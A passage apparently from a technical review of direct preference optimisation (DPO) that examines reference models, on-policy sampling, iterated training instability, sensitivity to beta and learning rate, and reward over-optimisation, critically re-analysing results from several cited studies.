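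| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | −2.86 | 95.8% |
| Iterated DPO, first round | −3.22 | 86.7% |
| Iterated DPO, fourth round | −2.96 | 99.9% |
| PPO from the Alpaca model | 1.69 | 99.5% |
| PPO after further tuning on safe responses | 4.47 | 99.6% |

Starting from the Alpaca model, DPO made answers somewhat safer but less helpful. Xu and colleagues blame the mismatch between the Alpaca responses and the SafeRLHF pairs. But part of the improvement from the second reference model came from that model being safer before DPO. Elsewhere they report a safety rate of 52.1% for a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B that is probably this model. If so, DPO added about 20 points to its safety rate and 14 to the Alpaca model's, so the better match accounts for about 6 points of the 16-point improvement.

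Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe improved both safety and helpfulness. Those pairs train the model to favour one harmful answer over another, which may do little to encourage a safe one. Removing pairs in which both responses were safe raised safety further but lowered helpfulness by more than five points. This drop is unsurprising, because those were the only pairs whose labels depended on helpfulness.

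Xu and colleagues ran iterated DPO by sampling new responses from the model, labelling them with a learned reward model, and using the model trained in each round as the reference for the next. This brought safety up to PPO's level but left helpfulness well below it. The reference, the responses and the labeller all changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

PPO's safety depended much less on the reference and barely changed, although its helpfulness also improved with the better reference. This is probably because PPO trains on responses the policy itself generates, so an unfamiliar dataset affects it mainly through the reward model. These are single runs, but a 44-point difference in safety from the same starting model is too large to be due to chance alone.

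### Moving the reference during training

If a frozen reference can hold a policy back, an obvious remedy is to update it. Trust-Region DPO (TR-DPO), which Gorbatovski and colleagues proposed in 2024, does this during training. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, model such updates as a mixture of the current policy $\pi_t$ and the original reference:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}^{(t)} \propto \pi_t^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\alpha}$$

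With $\alpha=0$ the reference never changes, and with $\alpha=1$ each round uses the latest policy as its reference.

A full update of the reference policy returns every margin to zero and every weight to one half. In the earlier example, the policy still favoured the rejected response by 10 in log-probability when the margin had reached 30. If the developer updates the reference at that point, the pair's weight rises back to one half, and a further margin of 10 makes the two responses equally likely. But the update also restores the weight of pairs that the policy has already learned, including any with the wrong label.

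Developers who update the reference policy during training give up a fixed anchor. Suppose the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and each round trains to its optimum. Each full update then multiplies the odds between two given responses by the same factor, so $n$ rounds have the same effect as one round with beta divided by $n$. With partial updates, the policy settles where a single run with beta multiplied by $1-\alpha$ would end.

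This can greatly exaggerate a weak preference. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the original reference, and 52.5% of people prefer the first. With beta at 0.1 and a fixed reference, the optimal policy chooses the preferred response 73% of the time. With $\alpha$ at 0.9, beta is effectively 0.01, and the policy eventually chooses it 99.995% of the time. A developer who updates the reference should therefore expect to need a larger beta.

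PPO can use a moving reference too. Xu and colleagues trained a 34-billion-parameter CodeLlama model on APPS, a set of programming problems, and let the reference follow a moving average of the policy. The model solved 44.4% of introductory problems within five attempts, up from 42.3%, and 9.1% of competition problems, up from 7.5%. On dialogue, the reward hardly changed (0.716 against 0.718). Xu and colleagues suggest that a frozen reference keeps the policy too close to the SFT model on difficult tasks, which would explain why the benefit appeared in programming.

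### Training without a reference

SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen proposed in 2024, replaces DPO's log-ratios with the per-token averages mentioned earlier and asks for a minimum gap between them, set by $\gamma$:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. Without the averaging, a longer response would nearly always score lower. DPO removes much of this length effect by subtracting the reference log-probability of the same response.

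SimPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly. Suppose the preferred response has an average log-probability of −1.2 and the rejected one −1.0. With $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$, the pair starts with a weight of 0.80, compared with 0.50 under DPO. The weight stays above one half until the preferred response's average is 0.5 higher than the rejected one's. A reference model that favours the rejected response therefore can't make SimPO stop early.

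In exchange, SimPO loses any measure of how far the policy has moved. Raising the average log-probability by 0.1 per token makes a 400-token response $e^{40}$ times as likely, and the loss has no term that measures this change. Only the shrinking weight, the learning rate and the length of training limit it. SimPO also loses DPO's link to the penalised reward objective, so its solution is no longer an optimal RLHF policy. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2025) gives efficiency as the reason for dropping the reference, but the saving is modest if developers compute the reference probabilities in advance.

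Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) replaces the anchor with supervised learning. Writing $p_w$ and $p_l$ for the geometric means of the two responses' token probabilities, its loss is

$$-\log p_w \;-\; \lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w} - \log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\right)$$

The first term in ORPO's loss is ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred response, and the second pushes the two responses apart, so ORPO can combine supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage. The supervised term helps keep the preferred response likely, but it ties the policy to the dataset instead of to the model it started from. If the preferred responses are worse than what the model could already write, this term pulls the model towards them.

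### Why pairs from elsewhere teach less

A preference dataset can be accurate and still say little about the responses the policy writes. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, work out how one gradient step changes the implicit reward of a response $y$. To a first approximation, the change is proportional to

$$p_{\mathcal D}(y)\,\big(P_w(y) - P_{w,\theta}(y)\big)$$

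where $p_{\mathcal D}(y)$ is how often the response appears in the data, $P_w(y)$ is how often it truly beats the responses paired with it, and $P_{w,\theta}(y)$ is how often the policy predicts that it will. DPO therefore raises responses that the policy underrates, and does so fastest for common ones. A response that appears in no pair gets no direct signal, even if the policy writes it every day.

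Kim and colleagues go further and state that such a response keeps exactly the same probability. In a softmax policy, its logit stays the same, but its probability can change whenever other logits do. Their formula also leaves out the shared parameters that cause likelihood displacement, and this displacement appeared in their own experiment when they took one full-batch step.

Errors on some responses also matter more than errors on others. Let $\delta(y,y')$ be the true reward difference between two responses minus the difference DPO has learned. Shi and colleagues prove that the policy falls short of the best penalised reward by at most

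$$\sum_{y,y'} \pi^*(y)\,\pi_\theta(y')\,\delta(y,y')$$

Each error is therefore weighted by the probability that the optimal policy writes the first response, multiplied by the probability that the current policy writes the second. A one-point error adds 0.25 to the bound if both probabilities are 0.5, but only one millionth if both are 0.001. Training on pairs from an unrelated model may correct many errors that add this little to the bound without correcting those that add more.

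The mix of pairs can also change the solution itself, as it did for the one-parameter policy described earlier. Chen and colleagues prove that this can happen even with a separate logit for every response, unless preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The earlier preferences of 73% for A over B, 73% for B over C and 80% for A over C break that model. With these same preferences, a uniform reference and beta at 0.1, the best policy makes A about 21,000 times as likely as B if nearly all sampled responses are B, but about 1,000 times as likely if B is rare and most comparisons are between A and C.

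### How sampling changes the speed of convergence

The choice of pairs also affects how quickly DPO approaches its solution. Shi and colleagues study a simple setting with a finite set of responses, a separate logit for each, Bradley-Terry labels and true rewards between 0 and 1. They assume that training uses the exact gradient. If it samples all responses equally often, the largest error $\delta$ after $T$ steps is at most $0.588^T$. With a sampler that adapts to the current policy, the bound is $0.611^{\,2^T-1}$:

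| Steps | Uniform sampling | Adaptive sampler |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.588 | 0.611 |
| 2 | 0.346 | 0.228 |
| 3 | 0.203 | 0.032 |
| 4 | 0.120 | 0.0006 |
| 5 | 0.070 | 0.0000002 |

Uniform sampling gives linear convergence, in which each step removes a fixed fraction of the error. The adaptive sampler gives quadratic convergence, in which each new error is at most proportional to the square of the last. Uniform sampling would need 29 steps to bring its bound down to the adaptive sampler's after five. A three-response example shows that uniform sampling can't give quadratic convergence in general.

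The difference comes from the slope of the sigmoid function. Near the solution, a pair with reward difference $z$ corrects its error in proportion to $\sigma'(z)$, which is 0.25 when the rewards are equal but 0.20 when they differ by one point. No single learning rate suits both pairs. Sampling each pair in proportion to $1/\sigma'(z)$ evens out the corrections, and one step of the right size then cancels the whole error except for terms of order $\delta^2$. Since

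$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(z)} = 2 + e^{z} + e^{-z},$$

a developer can do this by mixing two sources of pairs. The constant 2 calls for uniform pairs. The exponentials call for pairs in which one response tends to have a high reward and the other a low one. The true rewards are unknown, so the practical version uses DPO's implicit reward, and this substitution is why the sampler depends on the current policy.

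The adaptive sampler's advantage over uniform sampling largely depends on exact gradients. Shi and colleagues prove that, with noisy gradients, a version of the adaptive sampler reduces the error at a linear rate to within about 14 times the noise scale. They prove neither a similar guarantee for uniform sampling nor that it does worse. In their framework, ordinary on-policy DPO counts as uniform sampling because it doesn't favour pairs with large reward differences. Drawing pairs from the policy changes which responses training emphasises, but doesn't by itself produce quadratic convergence.

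They then tested the idea on language models, training for three rounds with a reward model as labeller. These are win rates against the reference policy on test prompts, with the spread across three seeds in brackets:

| Source of the two responses | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the reference | 73.3% (0.5) | 79.0% (0.9) |
| Both from the current policy | 78.3% (0.2) | 83.5% (0.9) |
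| One from each | 78.7% (0.2) | 82.1% (1.3) |
| Adaptive sampler | 80.7% (0.8) | 84.4% (1.7) |

Sampling from the current policy raised the win rate by about 5 points on each dataset. The adaptive sampler added another 2.4 points on Safe-RLHF, but its lead on the other dataset is smaller than the spread between seeds. The same reward model also scored the results, so these win rates measure how well DPO optimised for that model's scores and might not show over-optimisation.

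### Better responses in the pairs

Sampling several responses and keeping the best as one member of the pair can also strengthen the signal. Kim and colleagues analyse this with a model in which each response is a number, the reward is minus its squared distance from the correct number, and the policy is a normal distribution. In this model, the curvature of the DPO loss, which affects how fast training converges, is proportional to the average squared distance between the two responses.

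Two ordinary samples from the policy have an average squared distance of 2, with distance measured in units of the policy's standard deviation. If the policy's mean is $d$ units from the correct answer and the best of very many samples lands on that answer, the average squared distance between the best sample and an ordinary one is $d^2+1$. This is 10 at $d=3$, five times the usual value, but 1 at $d=0$. Selecting the best response therefore speeds up learning when the policy is far from its target and can slow it down when the policy is close.

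Their experiment on a real model gave modest gains. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model on UltraFeedback, then repeated the run with preferred responses that the model had generated and a reward model had selected. The second version beat the first in 52.7% of comparisons. Another round of training, using responses from the second version, produced a third that beat the second in 52.1% of comparisons and the first in 58.6%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the two smaller wins would imply that the third version beats the first about 55% of the time, so the 58.6% may be partly luck. The third version also had an extra round of training, so it is hard to tell how much of its gain came from better responses.

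### What can go wrong over many rounds

Sampling from the current policy brings back the feedback loop that a fixed dataset avoids. Chen and colleagues show that this loop can be unstable even with unlimited labels, no gradient noise and perfect optimisation in every round.

Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. If the pairs sample all three equally, the preferences cancel, and with a uniform reference the best policy is also uniform. If the pairs are instead sampled from a policy that leans slightly towards A, more of the comparisons involve A. C wins most of its comparisons with A and B loses most of its own, so the next policy leans towards C. For the same reason, later policies lean towards B and then towards A again.

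Whether these swings die out depends on $\alpha$, on beta, on the lead $a$ that each winner has over 50%, and on the share $\lambda$ of samples that come from the current policy instead of a fixed source. For DPO, the swings persist if

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{16}{3}\left(\frac{a\lambda}{\beta}\right)^2 \ge 1$$

Chen and colleagues define beta as the inverse of the usual beta, so the formula here is converted to the usual definition. With beta at 0.1, a fixed reference and fully on-policy sampling, each round multiplies a small swing away from equal probabilities by about 2.3. If only 40% of samples come from the current policy, the factor is 0.92 and the swings fade. When the reference mostly follows the policy, with $\alpha$ at 0.9, an on-policy share of 19% is enough to sustain the swings. With $\alpha$ at 1, any on-policy share is enough.

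If people instead agree on a ranking, and each round uses the last policy as its reference, the policy ends up always giving the top response. For DPO under the Bradley-Terry model, this happens because the moving reference keeps lowering the effective beta. On-policy sampling doesn't contribute, since the solution of each round doesn't depend on where the pairs came from. In IPO, however, sampling the better responses more often can by itself widen the gaps between their probabilities.

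In the normal-distribution model of Kim and colleagues, repeated DPO with an updated reference shrinks both the error in the mean and the variance towards zero. With beta at 0.1 and an initial variance of 1, both fall to 5% of their starting values after one round and 0.5% after ten. This concentration is desirable when a question has one correct answer, but when people have mixed preferences, it removes answers that many of them wanted.

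Chen and colleagues also prove a condition that guarantees iterated DPO converges, but it is too strict to be practical. With four responses, a uniform fixed source, half the samples on-policy and a fixed reference, it requires $\beta$ above 128. Lowering the on-policy share and keeping $\alpha$ small still favour convergence.

Their simulations used human ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset that scores responses on several qualities. They built preferences among four responses at a time and found cycles in 118 cases and a consistent ranking in 4,924. In runs of 3,000 rounds with IPO, a larger $\alpha$ or a larger $\lambda/\beta$ produced stronger swings in the cases with cycles and more concentrated policies in the cases with a consistent ranking. But they chose a quality at random for each comparison, which can create a cycle even when no person has cyclic preferences. They also trained no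 language model, so it remains unknown how often these cycles occur in real training. If they do occur, a few rounds could matter, because in the 60% example with fully on-policy sampling, four rounds multiply a small initial lean by about 28.

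## How sensitive is DPO to beta, learning rate and length of training?

A poor combination of settings can make a model worse than it was before DPO. The usual causes are a small beta, a high learning rate and repeated epochs, which all let the policy move further from the reference model. Developers can often find good settings in a few runs, but those settings may not work for another model or dataset.

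### The two roles of beta

Beta multiplies the whole DPO gradient, and it also appears inside the scalar weight. On the first step every weight is one half, so each pair's gradient is $\beta/2$ times the difference between its log-probability gradients. Later in training, beta determines how large a margin the policy needs to fit the labels. That margin is proportional to $1/\beta$:

| | Beta 0.01 | Beta 0.1 | Beta 0.5 |
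|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier on the first gradient | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Best margin if 73% of labels agree | 100 | 10 | 2 |
| Margin at which the weight falls to 0.01 | 460 | 46 | 9 |

A larger beta makes the first gradient larger, but the policy then needs to change less to reach the same loss. Under plain gradient descent, the first step increases the margin 50 times as much with beta at 0.5 as with beta at 0.01. The policy therefore moves further with the larger beta in a short run, but further with the smaller one if the run is long enough.

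Most developers use an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which largely removes the effect on the first gradient. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient, $\bar g$, and of its square, $\overline{g^2}$, and makes the update

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{\bar g}{\sqrt{\overline{g^2}} + \epsilon}$$

Multiplying every gradient by 50 multiplies both $\bar g$ and $\sqrt{\overline{g^2}}$ by 50, so the update stays the same apart from the effect of the tiny constant $\epsilon$. Therefore, early in training, the margin grows at about the same rate for all three values of beta.

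Adam only partly offsets the later shrinking of each pair's gradient weight. Pairs therefore still lose influence at a smaller margin when beta is larger, so the policy usually moves less.

With Adam, beta's effect on the gradient's size still matters if the loss has a second term, such as a supervised loss on the preferred response. Adam rescales the combined gradient of the two terms, so a larger beta gives the preference term a larger share of each update.

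This helps explain why researchers describe beta in opposite ways. The survey by Liu and colleagues calls it the strength of the KL penalty, so a larger beta keeps the model closer to the reference. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, calls a larger beta "higher alignment pressure". The first description fits the solution of the loss, while Pollanen's fits the first steps of plain gradient descent. Pollanen trained with AdamW, a version of Adam, so "pressure" is a doubtful name for what beta controlled in those runs.

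### A sweep of 13 beta values

Pollanen trained three 7-billion-parameter base models (Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B) at 13 values of beta from 0.0005 to 0.1. Each run started from a fresh copy of the base model and used LoRA with a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ for 200 steps of four pairs each, 800 pairs in total.

Pollanen then gave the models 14 short probes of logic, arithmetic, output format, negation and sycophancy (agreeing with false claims). A probe's score is the log-probability per token of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one, so a positive score means that the model favours the correct answer. These are some of the results for Mistral:

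| Beta | Logic | Format | Negation | Reported preference margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | −0.40 | 4.44 | 4.25 | 1.4 |
| 0.001 | −0.65 | −0.62 | 3.59 | 3.1 |
| 0.006 | −0.23 | −1.11 | 3.75 | 6.7 |
| 0.008 | 0.16 | −1.11 | 3.61 | 7.3 |
| 0.009 | −0.06 | −1.00 | 3.83 | 5.0 |
| 0.010 | 0.04 | −0.90 | 3.66 | 5.3 |
| 0.012 | 0.15 | −1.09 | 3.67 | 4.5 |
| 0.015 | −0.04 | −1.14 | 3.48 | 4.5 |
| 0.100 | −0.38 | −1.24 | 2.02 | 8.3 |

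The logic score was positive only at 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012. Pollanen compares this to a phase transition, where a small change in temperature turns ice to water. The average change in the preference margin from one training step to the next also fell by 37% between 0.008 and 0.009. The other models showed no such jump in logic. Llama's scores hardly moved, and Qwen's changed gradually.

The jump looks much less important when the probes are examined individually. The logic score averages only three probes. Mistral favoured the correct answer on one of them at every beta, on another at none, and on the third only at 0.001. It therefore got two out of three right at 0.001, where its average was lowest, and one out of three at every other beta, including those in the supposedly logical band. The positive averages are also small compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard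 deviation of about 0.13 across five seeds at a beta of 0.006.

Most of the sweep used one seed, and results from a single seed can be misleading. At a beta of 0.01, Mistral's sycophancy score was 1.25 in the main sweep but averaged −0.75 over five seeds in a later test. The variation between seeds depended heavily on the model. At a beta of 0.006, the standard deviation of the sycophancy score was 0.88 for Mistral and 0.02 for Llama.

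A larger preference margin did not reliably mean a more capable model. Across the 13 runs, the margin's correlation with the logic score was −0.91 for Llama and 0.27 for Mistral, though Llama's logic score was nearly constant, so its correlation describes only small changes. For Mistral, the margin was also negatively correlated with the format (−0.70) and negation (−0.64) scores. Choosing the run with the largest margin would have meant using a beta of 0.1, which gave Mistral its worst negation score.

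Pollanen does not say whether the reported margin is multiplied by beta, as it is in some training software. If it is, the underlying margin fell from 2,800 at the smallest beta to 83 at the largest, so a larger beta restrained the policy. If it isn't, the margin rose from 1.4 to 8.3, and a larger beta pushed the policy further.

Pollanen also tested whether training first at a higher beta changes the result. One set of Mistral runs trained for 200 steps at a beta of 0.01, and the other trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01. Over five seeds, the average logic score was 0.29 for the first set and −0.12 for the second (p = 0.032), and the average format score was −0.76 for the first and −1.02 for the second (p = 0.021). Pollanen concludes that a high beta does damage that lowering it cannot undo. But the second set also trained for twice as many steps, and there was no comparison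 with 400 steps at 0.01, so the extra training alone could have caused the lower scores.

### Over-optimisation

The original DPO paper left open whether the late decline in its dialogue runs was over-optimisation. This was already a known problem in RLHF. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by letting a fixed "gold-standard" reward model stand in for people. They trained a second reward model on its labels and optimised policies against that imperfect copy. With reinforcement learning, the gain in the gold-standard reward followed the curve

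$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The gain peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and is back to zero when $d$ reaches $e$ times that value.

The first systematic study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024), found that DPO also has this problem, even though it has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using seven values of beta for each of DPO, IPO and SLiC. SLiC uses a hinge loss that stops training on a pair once its margin is large enough. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

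For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference. A smaller beta led to a larger KL divergence. These runs used RMSProp, which rescales gradients much as Adam does, so the result fits the view that beta anchors the policy to the reference. The 1-billion-parameter model's win rate fell almost immediately, while the largest model's was less prone to fall. IPO kept the policy closer to the reference than DPO did, and the win rate of its largest model hardly fell.

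With the weakest constraints, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs performed best after only a quarter of an epoch. At a batch size of 128, that is about 180 updates, and the learning rate was warming up for the first 150 of them. The researchers evaluated only a few checkpoints in each run, so the true peak could have been somewhat earlier or later.

Neither the DPO loss nor the share of pairs the policy ordered correctly was closely related to the win rate, so a developer watching these numbers would not have noticed the decline. Gao and colleagues' curve fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ did about as well. The evidence that the win rate rises and then falls is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. A Gemma model showed the same pattern on Anthropic's dialogue data.

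They suggest that DPO overestimates the value of text it has not trained on. In their analysis, the implicit value of a partial response depends on all its possible continuations, including those that are not in the preference pairs. When beta is small, this value is close to that of the best continuation rather than the average, so a single overrated continuation has more influence. This could explain why a small beta leads to over-optimisation, but they did not test it directly.

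*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) tested a version of DPO that reweights the training data to resemble the current policy's own responses. It extended training to two epochs, with several values of beta and three seeds. At low values of beta, this version stayed much closer to the reference model than the other methods did and avoided their decline in performance. At a beta of 0.1, it moved further from the reference model than they did and performed better. It therefore worked over a wider range of beta, although the only results come from the team that proposed it.

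### Learning rate, epochs and batch size

Early open models seemed to confirm that DPO needs little tuning. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), the report on the Tülu 2 models, describes "stable training and performance improvements" with the same settings at every size up to 70 billion parameters. However, the models also began to write longer answers and became much worse at answering questions in languages other than English. *OLMo* (2024) then used the Tülu 2 settings (a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, a beta of 0.1 and three epochs) for a different family of models.

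*Tulu 3* (2024) reports a less favourable result. The team trained an early version of its 8-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback with the same learning rate, beta and number of epochs. The average benchmark score fell from 55.7 to 55.2.

The team had more success with length-normalised DPO, which divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens. Its values of beta look much larger but are not. For a 500-token response, a beta of 5 multiplies the total log-ratio by 0.01. These are the results, all with a batch size of 32:

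| Beta | Learning rate | Epochs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | | | 55.7 |
| 2 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 3 | 46.8 |
| 5 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 3 | 53.4 |
| 10 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 3 | 55.2 |
| 15 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 3 | 55.7 |
| 5 | $1\times10^{-7}$ | 3 | 56.1 |
| 5 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 1 | 57.3 |

The gap between the best and worst settings is 10.5 points. In the team's other experiments, the average score varied by only 1.7 points across 14 mixtures of preference data and by 0.7 points across five AI judges.

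The two runs that trained least scored best. Adam typically changes each parameter by no more than about the learning rate per step, so the learning rate times the number of steps is a rough limit on how far each parameter can move. UltraFeedback's 64,000 pairs make 2,000 steps per epoch. If we ignore changes in the learning rate during training, the product is 0.0006 for the run that scored 56.1, 0.001 for the one that scored 57.3, and 0.003 for the other four. Among those four, the score rose steadily with beta, as expected if a larger beta keeps the policy from training too far.

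The Tülu 3 team concluded that only length-normalised DPO improved on the starting model, but they tried six settings for it and only one for plain DPO. The plain DPO run used three epochs. Three of the five length-normalised runs with three epochs also ended below the starting score, so plain DPO might have done well with a single epoch.

The effect of batch size is harder to judge because it usually changes with other settings. If a developer quadruples the batch size and keeps the number of epochs the same, the noise in each gradient halves but the number of updates falls to a quarter, so an improvement could come from either. For the final 8-billion-parameter model, the Tülu 3 team raised the batch size to 128 and trained on about 271,000 pairs for one epoch. That makes about 2,100 updates, almost the same as in their best run on the smaller UltraFeedback dataset.

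### Seeds, dropout and numerical precision

*Tülu 3* reports one score for each setting, so small gaps could be chance. Part of the noise comes from the benchmarks themselves. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports standard deviations over three runs of each benchmark, averaged over 14 models, which range from 0.2 points on a test of factual recall to 1.5 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. If these errors are independent, an average over all 14 benchmarks has a standard deviation of about 0.2.

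If the Tülu 3 tests are about as noisy, the 3.9-point gap between one epoch and three is far too large to be a testing error. The half-point drop with plain DPO is less certain, since training with another seed could also change the score. The five-seed experiment on UltraFeedback described earlier suggests that ordinary settings give repeatable results, but Pollanen's runs suggest that results may not be repeatable with a base model, a small beta and only 800 pairs.

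Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and numerical precision could also matter. The Tülu 3 comparison varied neither, and Pollanen kept dropout at 0.05, so these experiments cannot show how large the effects are. We can still work out how they would arise.

If dropout is active in the policy but not in the reference, the two models give different log-probabilities even when their parameters are identical. So the initial margins are not exactly zero, and the scalar weights become noisy.

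The margin is a small difference between large numbers, so low precision can distort it. Between 512 and 1,024, the common bfloat16 format can represent only multiples of 4. Storing four total log-probabilities of about −800 in this format could shift the margin by up to 8. Low precision can also erase small updates. Near 0.01, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00006 apart, so adding $5\times10^{-7}$ to a parameter of that size has no effect. Developers can avoid both problems by computing the total log-probabilities and the margin in a 32-bit format and keeping a 32-bit copy of the parameters.

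### Do the remedies widen the range of settings that work?

Length normalisation gives beta the same effect on short and long responses. If every token's log-probability rises by 0.1, the log-ratio rises by 5 for a 50-token response and by 50 for a 500-token one, but the average per token rises by 0.1 in both. This should make it easier to reuse a beta on data with different response lengths. The choice of beta still matters, since lowering it from 5 to 2 reduced the Tülu 3 model's score by 6.6 points. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues instead tested an explicit penalty on length, and found that it did not prevent over-optimisation and might have made it worse.

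Early stopping helps if developers can tell when to stop. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* discusses stopping when the square root of the KL divergence reaches about 5.5 (a divergence of about 30). Developers would have to find that limit again for other models and data. Alternatively, they can test the model's answers at several checkpoints, since the loss does not show when answer quality peaks. Early stopping can make a run with a small beta or a high learning rate usable, but it replaces some of the tuning with evaluation.

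Adaptive methods change beta during training or for individual responses. SquaredPO, described earlier, in effect raises beta as a response becomes less likely. It tolerated four epochs of training largely because the model learned less, so it is unclear whether the method would work well over a wide range of settings.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Preference Optimization*, borrow PPO's clipping. Their method, P²O, takes several gradient steps on each batch and tracks how much each response's probability has changed since the first of them. Write $\rho$ for the ratio of its new probability to the old one, $\bar\rho$ for that ratio restricted to between 0.85 and 1.15, and $h$ for beta times the log-ratio against the reference. In the DPO loss, P²O replaces $\beta m_\theta$ with

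$$\min\big(\rho_w h_w - \rho_l h_l,\;\; \bar\rho_w h_w - \bar\rho_l h_l\big)$$

and it adds a KL penalty.

In P²O, a pair keeps a gradient after clipping because the ratio multiplies $h$, which depends on the policy. When the preferred response's ratio reaches the upper limit, the gradient of its log-probability is still multiplied by 1.15, so training continues to raise the response's probability. Liu, Jiang and colleagues say that clipping removes a pair's gradient once the policy has moved too far, but this is true of PPO, where the ratio multiplies a fixed advantage.

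The ratio also causes a problem when it is not clipped. The derivative of $\rho h$ with respect to the response's log-probability is

$$\rho\,\beta\left(1 + \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)$$

This becomes negative when the log-ratio drops below −1, and the loss then pushes the preferred response further down. For a 100-token response, a 1% fall in the probability of every token is enough. Without clipping, the method collapsed in tests, with a KL divergence of about 61. DPO does not contain the ratio that can reverse the gradient, so this result does not show that DPO needs clipping.

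The experiments comparing P²O with DPO used two GPT-2 models and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on 400 pairs from each of three datasets and tested on how often they ranked 100 other pairs correctly. With the smaller GPT-2 on Anthropic's dialogue data, P²O ended with a KL divergence of 0.87 per token, compared with 1.13 for DPO, even though P²O made three updates per batch and DPO made one. P²O's accuracy on the dialogue data was higher than DPO's for all three models. On Orca, a set of reasoning questions, it was higher for the smaller GPT-2 (85% against 80%) but lower for the larger GPT-2 (63% against 77%) and for Llama (73% against 80%). With 100 test pairs, the standard error of each accuracy is 4 to 5 points.

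When Liu, Jiang and colleagues raised beta from 0.05 to 0.5 in P²O, accuracy stayed between 54% and 56%. They argue that P²O therefore makes beta easy to choose, but these accuracies are barely distinguishable from the 50% expected by chance, and the researchers did not repeat the sweep with DPO. The reported margin, which is multiplied by beta, rose from 0.2 to 1.6. Dividing by beta gives 4 and 3.2, so the underlying margin hardly changed when beta rose tenfold, as one would expect in a short run with Adam. The KL divergence rose from 0.8 to 1.2, probably because a larger beta gave the preference term more weight relative to the fixed KL penalty.

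P²O also adds its own settings, including the number of steps per batch. Accuracy was 56% with three steps, but with five the KL divergence rose above 60 and accuracy collapsed. There is no good evidence yet that P²O works over a wider range of settings than DPO.

### How much tuning DPO needs

Developers have used very different learning rates. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that OLMo 2 needed significantly higher rates than those in the recipe for Llama 3.1. The best of the five rates tried for DPO was $2\times10^{-6}$, four times the rate for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) describes a search between $5\times10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$, with beta at 5 or 10. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) lists rates from $2.5\times10^{-6}$ to $2.5\times10^{-5}$ for a single 1-billion-parameter model, depending on the task and the data, all with beta at 0.05.

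The highest of these rates is 500 times the lowest. Some of this variation comes from differences in batch size, model size and the form of the loss. A team's choice of one rate also does not prove that another would have failed. Settings can carry over between related models. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) used $2.5\times10^{-6}$ for a small OLMo 2 model, close to the rate the OLMo 2 team had found best.

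DPO still works well on recent systems when the settings and data suit the model, though even a successful run can make some abilities worse. On Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, DPO raised the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 75.8 to 81.9, and the score on the 2025 AIME from 66.2 to 70.7. But the score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell from 83.9 to 80.6, a loss well beyond the usual testing noise.

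The claim that DPO needs "virtually no" tuning is therefore too strong. Tülu 2 shows that the same settings can work across model sizes, and the searches for OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 took only about five to ten runs each. But those runs were necessary because poor settings can do harm, as Mahadik and colleagues also found.

Changing the preference data can change the best learning rate. For the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ scored 72.7 on one mixture of preference data and $2\times10^{-7}$ scored 71.2. On the team's final mixture, the lower rate did better, scoring 74.4 against 71.1 for the higher rate.

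## When DPO and PPO are compared directly, which breaks down?

Both methods have broken down in direct comparisons, usually because the data or settings were unsuitable. DPO produced the worst collapse, leaving a programming model unable to solve any problems on one benchmark. In the same study, PPO with a small batch size cut the model's score on another benchmark by more than half. When researchers used the same preference labels for both methods and tuned both, the resulting models scored about the same, with PPO slightly ahead.

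In a collapsed run, the model loses most of an ability it had before training. A stable run may still score lower than the run it is compared with, but that is a much smaller problem.

### DPO's collapse on programming problems

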